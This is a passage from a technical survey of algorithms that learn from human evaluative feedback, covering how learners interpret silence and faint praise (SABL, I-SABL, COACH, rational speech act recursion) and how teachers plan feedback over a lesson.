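Silence from this owner is evidence that the action was right, and two silences after the same action are stronger evidence than one instance of praise. The silence rates depend on the owner's judgment of the action, which can be wrong, so each entry for silence has two terms. If the owner never misjudged an action, silence would raise the belief that the action was right to 0.875.

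The conclusion reverses for an owner with the opposite habits, who stays silent after 10 per cent of the actions judged right and 90 per cent of those judged wrong. Silence then lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.18. Praise and scolding have the same effect on the belief as before, because the silence rates cancel out of their likelihood ratios. A mistaken view of the teacher's habits therefore affects only the interpretation of silence.

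SABL applies the table as follows:

1. For each situation, give every action the same probability.
2. When a situation arises, take the action with the highest probability.
3. Record the teacher's last response before the next situation, or silence if there was none. Using only the last response lets the teacher correct a slip.
4. Multiply the probability of each possible target action by the probability of that response if it were the target.
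5. Rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose a dog can run in four directions, runs left, and hears nothing from the owner in the table. Left scores 0.25 × 0.64 and each of the others scores 0.25 × 0.16, so after rescaling, left has a probability of 0.57 and the others have 0.14 each.

A learner seldom knows a teacher's silence rates in advance, but it can infer them. Once praise and scolding have shown which actions are right in some situations, the learner can check whether this teacher tends to stay silent after right actions or after wrong ones. A second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), infers the rates using expectation maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when some of its quantities are hidden.

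I-SABL starts from a guess at the target policy. Supposing the guess is right, it works out how well every possible pair of silence rates would explain the history. It never settles on one pair, but averages over all of them, giving more weight to those that fit better. From this average it calculates how much one silence should count, and in each situation it picks the action with the highest value of

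A × (praises − scoldings) + B × silences,

where all three counts refer to that action. This gives a new guess at the policy, and the algorithm repeats the process until the guess stops changing. If the rates in the table were certain, A would be ln 9, or about 2.2, and B would be ln 4, or about 1.4, so a silence would count for a little under two-thirds of a praise. For the owner with the opposite habits, B would be about −1.5.

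Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues tested both algorithms with people in an online game. Every two seconds a rat approached a cornfield from one of twelve points around the screen, and participants used praise and scolding to train a dog to run towards it. The first study compared SABL with two algorithms that counted praise as 1 and scolding as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. SABL learned the task perfectly in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for the other two. In this study SABL assumed that participants were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, which makes silence uninformative, so its advantage came entirely from how it used praise and scolding.

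The second study, which recruited only from dog-training forums, compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. The algorithms did equally well at first and I-SABL did better only towards the end, as would be expected if it needed some explicit feedback before it could interpret a lack of feedback. Both studies counted only sessions that the participant had declared finished. Only 71 of 126 people in the first study and 26 of 43 in the second finished at least one session, so the percentages describe the more persistent trainers.

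Trainers differed in which actions they responded to. Across the 227 sessions in the two studies, 125 trainers usually praised right actions and let wrong ones pass, 93 usually responded to both, six mainly scolded, and three rarely responded at all. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, then recruited paid online workers, who were far more likely to respond to both right and wrong actions. They did so in 151 of 178 sessions with a dog, and relied mainly on praise in only 25. Many of the earlier participants were dog trainers, and dog training favours treats over punishment. A learner that assumed silence meant "wrong" would therefore have suited the earlier participants much better than the online workers.

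A learner that assumes the wrong feedback habit can do worse than one that ignores the teacher's silence. In a simulation with a teacher who mostly scolded, a SABL learner that correctly assumed this habit needed an average of 51 steps and 11 explicit responses to identify the target policy. One that ignored silence needed 191 steps and 37 responses, and one that assumed a teacher who mostly praised failed in most runs. I-SABL, which had to infer the habit, took 76 steps and 15 responses.

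Telling people what silence will mean may not solve the problem. Cederborg and colleagues told half of their volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The first instruction reduced the learner's average scores from 462 and 413 to 447 and 371, while the second left them almost unchanged. Whatever the instructions, the learner did better when it treated silence as approval. People may naturally stay silent when things are going well, but the learner may also have gained simply by copying the recorded moves, which were better than random ones. Even made-up labels that marked every move as good worked better than labels that marked every move as bad.

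### How the choice of hypotheses changes what is learned

The dog on the path learned nothing about tile 3 because its eight hypotheses included every combination of steps, and evidence about one tile didn't change its beliefs about the others. If a learner's hypotheses leave out some combinations, evidence about one tile can also teach it about tiles it has never visited.

A dog stands in the middle of a lawn with a gate in each corner. It knows that its owner wants it to go to one of the gates, and considers all four equally likely. It steps north, towards both northern gates, and its owner praises it. The owner always responds and has an error rate of 0.1, so praise has a probability of 0.9 if the goal is a northern gate and 0.1 if it is a southern one. Multiplying these by the prior probability of 0.25 gives 0.225 for each northern gate and 0.025 for each southern one, which rescale to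 0.45 and 0.05.

That one word has raised the probability the dog assigns to north being a good step from 0.5 to 0.9 on every tile below the top row, though the dog has visited only two tiles. If it now steps west and hears praise again, the probability of the north-west gate rises to 0.81. A learner that treated each tile separately would have to hear praise or scolding on all of them.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues used this method in the simulation with the teacher who mostly scolded. The learner moved around a grid of 225 squares and considered 48 possible goals. The teacher might also want it to avoid either, both, or neither of two kinds of obstacle, so the learner had 48 × 4 = 192 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the researchers worked out the best route from every square beforehand, which is how the learner could identify a policy for the entire grid from as few as 11 explicit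 responses.

The drawback is that the learner can never discover a goal that is missing from its list. Suppose the owner wants the dog to go to a birdbath halfway along the northern edge, and so praises steps north and scolds steps east and west. Scolding a step east favours one northern gate, and scolding a step west favours the other, so the two cancel out. The dog remains certain that it should go to a gate but undecided about which.

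A prior that includes the correct hypothesis can still slow learning if it favours the wrong ones. Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave one of their action-signalling learners a uniform prior over all 2,592 policies in its yard. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be optimal for some assignment of rewards of −1, 0 or 1 to the tiles. Participants generally taught the first learner more quickly, even though the second had fewer policies to consider. When participants praised steps along the path, the second learner inferred that the path tiles might be rewarding in themselves, and it needed further feedback to learn that only the goal was.

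### When feedback depends on how well the learner is doing

Every algorithm so far assumes that the teacher's response to an action depends only on the action and the target policy, and multiplies probabilities accordingly. The order of events therefore doesn't matter, and praise on the first day is as good evidence as praise on the fiftieth. The experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues described in the first section contradicts this assumption. People approved of a step by a dog that had been doing badly and disapproved of the same step by one that had been doing well.

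Inverting the wrong model of the teacher can make a learner confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a dog can take one of three actions, worth 0.2, 0.5 and 1 to its owner. If the dog nearly always takes the worst, the advantage of the middle action is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, so an owner who reports the advantage praises the dog for taking it. Once the dog has learned to take the best action, the advantage of the middle one is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the owner scolds the dog for taking it. If the middle action has received five approvals and three disapprovals in total, Advise with C = 0.8 assigns probability 0.94 to that action being right.

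SABL is vulnerable to the fading praise described in the first section. With the rates used above for a teacher who praises right actions and stays silent after wrong ones, five silences outweigh three praises.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as a report of the advantage. COACH doesn't keep a list of hypotheses. It keeps a policy with adjustable parameters θ, which might be the weights of a neural network, and after each response it changes them by

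Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a),

where α is a learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability that the learner would take the action it took, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the learner takes some actions more often than others, and so receives more feedback on them.

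Suppose the dog on tile 2 has a single parameter θ, steps forward with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−θ)), and starts at θ = 0. With α = 1, praise worth 0.5 for a forward step raises θ by 0.25 and the probability of stepping forward from 50 to 56 per cent. For a dog that already steps forward 95 per cent of the time, the same praise raises the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If its owner then stops praising it, the probability stays at 95 per cent.

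If the feedback is the advantage, these changes follow, on average, the direction that most increases the total reward the teacher would assign to the learner's behaviour. COACH therefore settles on a policy that no small adjustment would improve, though a very different policy might still be better. The proof also holds if the teacher measures actions against some other standard, provided that the standard is the same for every action in a given state, because adding a constant to all the feedback in that state has no effect on average. The people who scolded a mediocre dog for its usual step may have been comparing it with a better dog, and COACH can still learn from feedback of that kind.

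One of COACH's designers tested it by training a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, so the algorithm credited feedback to the robot's action six steps earlier and spread some of it over the steps before that. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each.

The comparison algorithm was TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action it expects to earn the most. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies TAMER as replacing the task's reward, and COACH and Advise as guiding the learner without replacing it. TAMER learned three of the five behaviours but failed on the two the trainer built from simpler parts, and it kept forgetting earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer used a rapid burst of rewards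 to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and later gave it a single reward for doing so. That reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER's estimate of the feedback for staying fell and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

The demonstration exposes a flaw in treating praise as a quantity, but it is weak evidence that COACH suits ordinary people, because its only trainer had helped to design the algorithm. Unlike the Bayesian learners, COACH also can't rule out a whole class of goals after one word of praise or learn from silence. In principle, a learner could combine the strengths of both approaches by using a feedback model in which the probability of each response also depends on what the learner was doing at the time. It would then have to consider what the teacher believed about its abilities as well as what the teacher wanted.

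### Work from 2025 and 2026

The problem of silence has reappeared with chatbots, whose users rarely rate an answer but may copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if it is satisfactory and the user would bother to copy it on that occasion. Suppose half of all answers are satisfactory. If users copy 90 per cent of the satisfactory answers to factual questions, an uncopied answer has a 9 per cent chance of being satisfactory. If they copy only 10 per cent in casual conversation, the chance is 47 per cent. This is SABL's model with a teacher who never gives negative feedback and never makes a mistake, except that the silence rate varies with the question.

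Their method estimates both how satisfactory each answer is and how likely the user was to act. They prove that it gives unbiased results if it assigns the right probabilities to the possible reasons for silence. This condition is hard to meet, because the data show only how often users copy answers. If users copy 9 per cent of answers to some kind of question, it might be that 10 per cent of the answers are good and users copy most of those, or that 90 per cent are good and users rarely copy them. The method worked well in their experiments, but they created the silences by hiding ratings in existing collections of rated answers.

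Other researchers have worked on how far to trust each teacher. Advise must be given its teacher's accuracy in advance, a requirement that Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) removed in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner estimates the accuracy of several trainers while it estimates the right actions, so a trainer who often disagrees with reliable trainers has less influence. If a trainer's estimated accuracy falls below 0.5, the learner treats that trainer's approval as evidence against an action. It also asks for feedback only on the actions it is least sure about. It learned faster in most of the tasks tested, which included controlling blood glucose in simulated patients with diabetes. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), advisers instead report how uncertain they are, and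 the learner applies advice about a state to the actions that lead there.

Erskine and colleagues also simulated their trainers, a common practice in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from human preferences, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors. A simulated trainer usually follows the same feedback model that the learner assumes, so such tests show that the inference works when the model is true but provide little evidence about whether it is true.

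Real feedback can look quite different. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people scored a learner in real time as it played three games, and many gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of behaviour. If this was carelessness, a learner can allow for it by assuming a higher error rate. But if people were responding to whether the learner had improved, assuming a higher error rate would make it discard information that a model like COACH's could use.

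## Adding a teacher who anticipates the learner's interpretation

A literal learner assumes a fixed feedback model, so it does not consider why the teacher chose "good" over "very good". A student whose tutor often writes "excellent" has reason to wonder why the tutor marked an essay "good". Modelling this reasoning requires a pedagogic teacher, who works out what the learner will conclude from each possible response, and a pragmatic learner, who knows that the teacher does this. The mathematics comes from research on teaching by example and on the interpretation of language.

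### Two versions of the recursion

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who conveys a concept h by showing examples d:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner more confident in the right concept. The exponent α is the teacher's rationality parameter. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1, so the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would make the learner twice as confident. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice rule in place of a fixed feedback model.

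The teacher's and learner's equations each depend on the other's solution. Shafto and colleagues therefore start with a teacher who picks true examples at random. They work out what a learner should conclude from that teacher's examples, then how a teacher should choose examples for that learner, and repeat these steps until the numbers stop changing. The starting point matters because the equations usually have more than one solution.

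Their smallest example amounts to a line of three squares that hides a stretch of one, two or three adjacent squares. The teacher picks two squares and says whether each is inside the stretch. Suppose the stretch covers all three. Showing the two end squares identifies it, since no shorter stretch contains both. Showing the middle square and either end leaves two possibilities. The learner's belief in the truth would therefore be 1 after seeing the two ends and 1/2 after seeing either other pair. A teacher with α = 1 shows the two ends half the time, compared with a third of the time for a random teacher.

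This also changes how the learner should interpret the less helpful pairs. A literal learner that sees that the left and middle squares are inside is undecided between the two-square stretch and the full one. A pragmatic learner gives the full stretch a probability of only 3/7, because a teacher teaching the full stretch would probably have shown the far end.

The rational speech act model applies the same reasoning to words. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, considered a speaker who uses one word to pick out one of several objects. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set the model out in three layers. A literal listener takes a word u to mean any state s of which it is true. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind:

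P_speaker(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ln P_literal(s | u) − C(u)])

Here C(u) is the cost of saying u, such as the effort of a long word. If the cost is zero, the exponential and the logarithm cancel and leave P_literal(s | u)^α, which is the pedagogic teacher's rule. A pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker model to infer s from u.

Suppose there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who means the blue circle could say "circle", which is true of nothing else, so with α = 1 they say "blue" only a third of the time. If they mean the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so they say "blue" half the time. The listener should therefore give the blue square a probability of 0.6.

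Frank and Goodman had 263 people bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. Another 276 bet without knowing what the word meant. Their bets measured how much each object stood out, and the model used them as its priors. The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' average bets at 0.99, or at 0.87 without the easy cases in which it predicted 0 or 100 per cent.

Apart from the cost term, the models differ in where they start and stop. The pedagogical model starts with a teacher who picks at random and continues until the answer is stable. The basic speech act model starts with a listener who interprets each word literally, and stops after one speaker and one further listener. Shafto and colleagues add that teaching usually conveys generalities through examples that have a natural meaning, while the language models concern particular objects and conventional words. Evaluative feedback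 falls in between, because a target policy is general but "good" is a conventional word.

### Choosing a grade instead of an example

In both models the teacher or speaker moves first. With evaluative feedback, the learner's action a in state s fixes what the teacher is judging, and the teacher chooses only the signal f. The combined equations become

P_teacher(f | s, a, π*) ∝ [P_learner(π* | s, a, f) × exp(−C(f))]^α

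P_learner(π* | s, a, f) ∝ P_teacher(f | s, a, π*) × P(π*)

where π* is the target policy, as before. In the first equation the probabilities sum to one over the available signals, for whichever action the learner happened to take.

A pragmatic learner can replace the fixed formula used by Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner with P_teacher(f | s, a, π*). Before calculating anything, the modeller must decide which signals a teacher could give in each case. A signal that starts with zero probability stays at zero in every round, because the teacher can never lead the learner to the truth with a signal that the learner thinks rules it out. If owners sometimes call a clumsy first attempt "very good", the starting model must give that exaggeration a nonzero probability.

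### How faint praise becomes criticism

Suppose an action can be best, acceptable or wrong, and the learner considers the three equally likely. The teacher has three grades, none of which takes any effort to give. "Very good" is true only of the best action, "good" is true of the best and acceptable ones, and "bad" is true only of the wrong one.

A literal teacher picks a true grade at random, and so calls the best action "good" half the time and an acceptable one "good" every time. A learner who hears "good" from this teacher should believe that the action was best with probability

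(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

Now suppose the teacher anticipates this, with α = 1. After the best action, "very good" would give the learner a belief of 1 in the truth and "good" would give it a belief of 1/3, so the teacher says "good" with probability (1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 1/4. After an acceptable action, "good" is still the only true grade. A learner who knows this and hears "good" should assign probability (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 1/5 to the action having been best. The table shows the next steps of the calculation and the same calculation for α = 2.

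| Round of recursion | Chance that the best action earns only "good" (α = 1) | Belief in "best" after hearing "good" (α = 1) | The same belief with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (literal teacher) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/11 |
| Second | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/123 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/9 | about 1/15,000 |

If p is the belief in one row, the belief in the next row is 1 ÷ ((1/p)^α + 2). With α = 1, the denominator grows by 2 each round, so the belief approaches 0 and "good" comes to mean "acceptable and no better". With α = 0, the belief stays at 1/3. With α = 0.5, it settles at 1/4. The meaning therefore never becomes exact if the teacher chooses carelessly enough.

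Before the teacher gives feedback, the learner believes with probability 1/3 that its action is best. Hearing "good" from a literal teacher only rules out "wrong" and leaves that probability unchanged. After one round of recursion, "good" lowers the probability to 1/5, and in that sense faint praise acts as criticism. The action-signalling learner can't draw this conclusion, because it treats even mild praise as evidence that the action was right.

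The change helps both the teacher and the learner. Averaged over the three kinds of action, the learner's belief in the truth rises from 0.78 with a literal teacher and learner to 0.87 after one round with a pedagogic teacher and a pragmatic learner. The same three grades are used in both cases.

Starting from the literal listener of the speech act model gives slightly different numbers. That listener ignores how often a teacher would use each word, so it begins with a belief of 1/2 that "good" means best, and the next two rounds lower this to 1/4 and 1/6. The cost term can weaken the criticism implied by "good". Suppose the owner gives "very good" by fetching a special biscuit from a high shelf, at a cost of ln 2 (about 0.7), which halves its weight in the owner's choice. The owner is then equally likely to give either grade after the best action, and the first round gives 1/3 instead of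 1/4, so mild praise is less of a criticism when it comes from someone who rarely gives more.

The learner's prior matters too. Suppose a skilled dog takes the best action 80 per cent of the time, an acceptable one 10 per cent and a wrong one 10 per cent. After one round with α = 1 and no costs, "good" lowers the dog's belief that it took the best action only from 0.8 to 0.78. Scontras and colleagues likewise point out that, in language, a listener can notice what a remark implies and still think the implication is probably false.

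These equations still leave out the teacher's beliefs about the learner's competence. In the praise and criticism paradox described earlier, people took praise badly when the teacher knew how able they were. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explain this, because its feedback depends only on whether the action was correct. They suggest making feedback also depend on how competent the teacher believes the learner to be. Recursion alone would not add that belief to the model, so the modeller would have to include it as another thing for the learner to infer.

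### When recursion changes nothing

Suppose the teacher must always say either "right" or "wrong" and is always accurate. After a right action, "right" is the only true signal, so the teacher uses it with probability 1 whatever α is. The same holds for "wrong" after a wrong action. Every round therefore returns the literal teacher unchanged.

Recursion can improve on a teacher who picks true signals at random only if, in at least one case, the teacher has two or more true signals available and one would leave the learner more confident in the truth than another. If a teacher can say "good" or "fine", but both words are true of exactly the same actions, choosing between them doesn't help the learner.

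Mistakes need separate treatment because the teacher does not choose them. Suppose a teacher's labels are accurate 80 per cent of the time, as in the Advise example in the previous section. If the modeller feeds these error rates into the recursion with α = 1, a single "right" raises the learner's belief from 0.5 to 0.8, just as it would without the recursion. With α = 2, it raises the belief to 0.94, as if a teacher who cared more about the learner would make fewer mistakes. It is safer to apply the recursion to the label the teacher means to give and add the errors afterwards.

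So the gains have to come from grades, silence and the choice of when to comment. Silence can work exactly like faint praise. If an owner never scolds, a wrong action always meets silence, while a right action may meet praise or silence. If right and wrong actions are equally likely beforehand, an action met with silence was right with probability 1/3 for a literal owner, 1/5 after one round and 1/7 after two. The previous section's SABL algorithm had to be given the teacher's silence rates or estimate them. Here the rates follow from the owner's aims. After one round, for example, the owner is silent after a quarter of right actions and all wrong ones.

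An owner who can scold but dislikes doing so produces a similar pattern. Suppose scolding carries a penalty of ln 4 (about 1.4), praise and silence carry none, and the literal listener learns nothing from silence. After one round with α = 1, the owner is silent after a third of right actions and two-thirds of wrong ones, so silence lowers the belief that an action was right from 1/2 to 1/3. This could explain why many of the dog trainers in the previous section praised right actions and did not respond to wrong ones, though nobody measured how much they disliked scolding.

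Choosing when to comment gives the teacher back some control over what to judge. Suppose a dog always walks across three mats in order, and its owner wants it to learn to sit on one of them. The owner has one biscuit and can give it at any mat up to and including the right one, so a biscuit at the second mat means the right mat is the second or third. If the owner picks among the permitted mats at random, the dog should assign probability 0.6 to the second mat. If the owner instead anticipates the dog's interpretation, with α = 1, the probability rises to 0.73, because an owner who wanted the third mat would probably have saved the biscuit for that mat.

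### The rectangle experiment

The best-known test of this kind of reasoning used examples instead of feedback. Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game in which the concept to be learned was a rectangle on a square board. Eighteen began as teachers. For each of 30 rectangles, they chose two points to help a learner find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. They then became learners and drew rectangles to fit pairs of points that a teacher had supposedly chosen. Another 26 students did only the learning task. The remaining 29 picked their own points and found out whether each was inside.

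After an adjustment for area, 87 per cent of the points that teachers placed inside a rectangle were in its corners, and 97 per cent of those they placed outside were in the band nearest its edge. Learners who saw two inside points that they believed a teacher had chosen tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners. They also drew its edges close to any outside points, whereas learners who had picked their own points did neither.

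Results were less consistent for pairs with one point inside and one outside. Students who had taught first tended to put the inside point in a corner, as the model predicted. Those who had only learned tended not to, even though they also believed that a teacher had chosen the points.

The experiment is good evidence that teachers choose examples with the learner in mind, but weaker evidence for a long recursion. Opposite corners rule out the most alternatives even for a literal learner, so a teacher needs only one round of reasoning to choose them. The learners' behaviour also has another possible explanation. Shafto and colleagues note that a learner who assumed that someone had picked two points at random from inside the rectangle would also draw a fairly tight one, though not quite as tight. The students who picked their own points also saw different points from the others, so the groups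 differed in more than what they believed about a teacher.

Their second experiment varied the story and the examples separately to address this problem. First, 28 people each chose three lines to teach someone else the range of lengths in a set of 27. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, whereas random choice would mostly have given medium ones. Another 84 people then each saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the set. Some saw a teacher's lines and others saw random ones, and within each group some were told that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that they were random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range, which is what a pragmatic learner should do if a helpful teacher would have shown the extremes.

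### Whether the result carries over to feedback

A teacher who can only give feedback can't choose examples, such as a point in a corner. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* examined whether people still reason about the learner's beliefs when they can only grade its choices. Each of 243 participants knew which of 64 objects was the target, and graded the choices of a computer program from "very bad" to "very good" as it tried to learn the target. The objects varied in six features, such as shape and colour, each with two values.

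The program's first three choices were always the same. The first object shared nothing with the target, the second shared its shape, and the third shared its shape and colour. The fourth also shared two features with the target, but which two depended on the version of the program. The average grades for the fourth choice, on a scale from −2 to 2, were as follows.

| Features shared with the target on the fourth choice | Average grade |
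|---|---|
| Shape (right twice before) and pattern (new) | −0.27 |
| Colour (right once before) and pattern (new) | −0.93 |
| Tone and pattern (both new) | −1.32 |

All three objects were equally close to the target and worth the same number of points, so a teacher who graded only the object would have given all three the same mark. Participants evidently considered the learner's previous actions, which is an essential part of the recursion.

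But the teachers didn't give the most informative grades. They graded the learner that had found two new features most harshly, although strong praise would have told it the most about the target. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* attributes this to an effort to establish common ground, with teachers wanting the learner to hold on to one feature before moving to the next because they couldn't be sure what it had understood. The teachers might also have been annoyed at a learner that had abandoned a correct answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers did not fit a recursive model to the grades. Shape was always the feature the learner had got right twice and colour the one it had got right once, so the difference between the first two grades may also reflect how noticeable those features are.

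The experiment also didn't test how a person would interpret the grades, so the rectangle result applies only in part. People who give feedback seem to consider what the learner believes, but it doesn't follow that they choose grades by the pedagogic teacher's rule, or that learners take "good" to mean "not the best".

### How many levels of reasoning the model needs

One objection to the analysis in the table of faint praise is that few people who hear "good" work out how the teacher expected them to interpret it. Shafto and colleagues accept that such explicit reasoning would be extremely demanding, and more so with each added level. They reply that the equations describe the result of the reasoning, which people may reach in another way.

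One such route is to remember which examples suited a concept when teaching it, and to use that memory when learning instead of working through the recursion. This would explain the mixed pairs in the rectangle experiment. A third experiment, in which 86 students taught or learned how three variables affected one another, showed a similar pattern. Students who had taught first showed all four predicted effects, while those who had only learned from a supposed teacher showed two. However, Shafto and colleagues proposed the memory explanation after seeing the results, and teaching first may instead have made students pay more attention to the teacher's point of view.

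Another reply is that the model seldom needs many levels. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, start from a person who acts without considering any observer, and build up to an observer who knows that the person is demonstrating something. They note that these hierarchies could continue forever, but in practice gain their predictive power within a few levels. In the faint-praise example, each round also has a smaller effect than the last. With α = 1, the first round lowers the belief in "best" by 0.13, the second by 0.06 and the third by 0.03.

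*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) describes an experiment in which one neural network learned to teach rectangles to another by showing it points. When the two networks learned together, they developed a private code in which the teacher's points had no clear relation to the rectangle. When the student instead learned from random points first, and the teacher then learned to suit that student, one round was enough for the teacher to choose points near opposite corners. Further rounds did not make its choices easier for people to understand.

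It can also be hard to tell from behaviour how many levels people use. In the faint-praise example, one round with α = 2 gives a belief of 1/11, and so do four rounds with α = 1. Someone with this belief could be reasoning deeply about a somewhat careless teacher or briefly about a more careful one. Asking people only what "good" means could not distinguish the two. Counting how often teachers say "good" after the best action could not either, because the rate is 1 in 10 in both cases.

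In a normative model, the right number of levels of reasoning depends on the other party. A learner should reason exactly one level beyond its teacher. If an owner picks at random among the true grades, the correct belief after "good" is 1/3, and a dog that reasons further and reaches 1/5 or 1/7 has misjudged its owner.

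## Choosing feedback over a whole lesson

The teacher in the previous section chose one signal for one action. A whole lesson is harder to plan because each signal also changes what the learner tries next, and a teacher who can only evaluate must wait for the learner to act. The most accurate signal for an action may therefore not be the best one.

Suppose the dog on the three-tile path starts every walk on tile 3, next to the door, and its owner wants it to know the way home from all three tiles. If the dog happens to step into the house and the owner praises it, it goes straight in on every later walk. It never stands on tile 1 or tile 2, so the owner can't teach it what to do there. To teach the whole policy, the owner has to discourage the dog from going in, coax it back to tile 1, and then reverse the lesson by teaching it to walk toward the house.

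Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) posed a four-tile version of this problem in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*. Their simulated dog maximised reward but chose at random one time in ten. They used a computer to search for the strategy that would teach it in the fewest steps. The best strategy was to drive the dog to the far end with as little reward and punishment as possible, so that there would be less to undo, and then teach it to come back. This took 11 steps on average.

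### Four ways to choose a grade

The search task in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, described in the previous section, is convenient for comparing teaching strategies. The learner has 14 choices to find the target among the 64 objects. The target is worth 100 points and every other object is worth 1.

A teacher whose feedback matches the true reward gives all 63 wrong objects the same low grade. The learner can then eliminate only one object at a time, and has a 22 per cent chance of finding the target in 14 choices.

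Grading by distance means giving higher grades to objects that share more features with the target. If the scale is fine enough to register every improvement, the learner can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that raise its grade, and reach the target within eight choices.

The teacher could instead pick the grade that would most increase this learner's belief in the truth. Suppose the first object shares none of its six features with the target, and the learner takes "very bad" to mean exactly that. Only one object differs from the first in all six features, so a single grade identifies the target. If the learner takes "very bad" to mean "not this one", the same grade rules out only the first of the 64 objects.

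A teacher who plans ahead also considers what the learner will choose next and what behavior there will then be to evaluate. Only such a teacher has a reason to scold a dog for entering the house it is supposed to enter.

The people who taught in the experiment did not follow any of the simpler strategies exactly. On the fourth choice, they gave different grades to three objects that were equally close to the target and worth the same number of points, which neither mirroring nor distance can explain on its own. Mirroring also can't explain why, earlier in the lesson, the average grade rose when the learner went from no correct features to one, although the learner's points stayed the same. That rise fits grading by distance, so people may have combined distance with something else.

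The teachers were also not maximising information at each step, since they were harshest on the learner that had found two new correct features. A wish to establish common ground, mentioned in the previous section, could explain this, but so could a simpler rule. A teacher might compare each choice with the one before, and penalise a lost feature more than they reward a new one. That learner had also lost two features, while the others had lost one each. If losing the shape also seemed worse than losing the colour, the rule would reproduce the whole pattern. It requires the teacher to remember one earlier choice, but not to form any view of what the learner believes.

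The experiment can't settle this or show whether people were planning ahead. The program made the same first four choices whatever grades it received, so the teachers had no real influence over what it tried.

### A teacher who plans ahead

In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019) worked out how to plan a lesson for a learner that chooses its own questions. The learner faces a multi-armed bandit problem. In each round it picks one of several options, or "arms", such as a film to recommend or a word to ask about, and receives a 1 or a 0. It tries to collect as many 1s as it can.

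Each arm has a list of features x, and pays off with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−θ·x)),

where θ is a list of weights that the learner has to discover, and θ·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Similar arms have similar features, so an answer about one arm is evidence about others. To choose an arm, the learner draws one possible θ at random from its current beliefs and picks the arm that would be best if that θ were true. This method, called Thompson sampling, leads it to try promising arms often and doubtful ones occasionally.

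A naive teacher mirrors the true reward, and so answers 1 as often as the arm pays off. A planning teacher knows the true weights, θ\*, and also how the learner learns, and can therefore predict where each answer will lead. Peltola and colleagues treat the planner's task as a Markov decision process, which is the kind of problem the dog faces on the path, except that here the learner takes the place of the path:

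- The state is the history of the learner's choices and the teacher's answers.
- The teacher's available actions are the answers 1 and 0.
- The learner's way of updating its beliefs and choosing arms determines the next state.
- The teacher's reward is θ\*·x for each arm the learner goes on to pick.

In one example, ten arms are arranged in a row, and the chance of a payoff has two peaks, with the higher one to the right of arm 6. The learner first tries arm 6, which pays off only 6 per cent of the time. A naive teacher will almost certainly give feedback of 0. The planner gives 1, because this makes the learner more likely to try arms near the higher peak next. That feedback is misleading about arm 6 but improves the rest of the lesson.

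### A learner that expects a plan

A learner that takes the planner's answers literally will form some false beliefs about particular arms. One that knows the teacher is planning can avoid this by inverting the plan. If the teacher looks one step ahead, the probability of answer y is proportional to

exp(β × θ·x̄),

where β is the teacher's rationality parameter and x̄ is the average of the features of the arms that a literal learner would try next after hearing y. The current arm does not appear in the formula, because the learner has already chosen it and the teacher can't change that. A 1 therefore means "the arms you would try after a 1 are better than those you would try after a 0". The learner applies Bayes' rule to this model of the teacher, as in the previous sections, to update its beliefs about θ.

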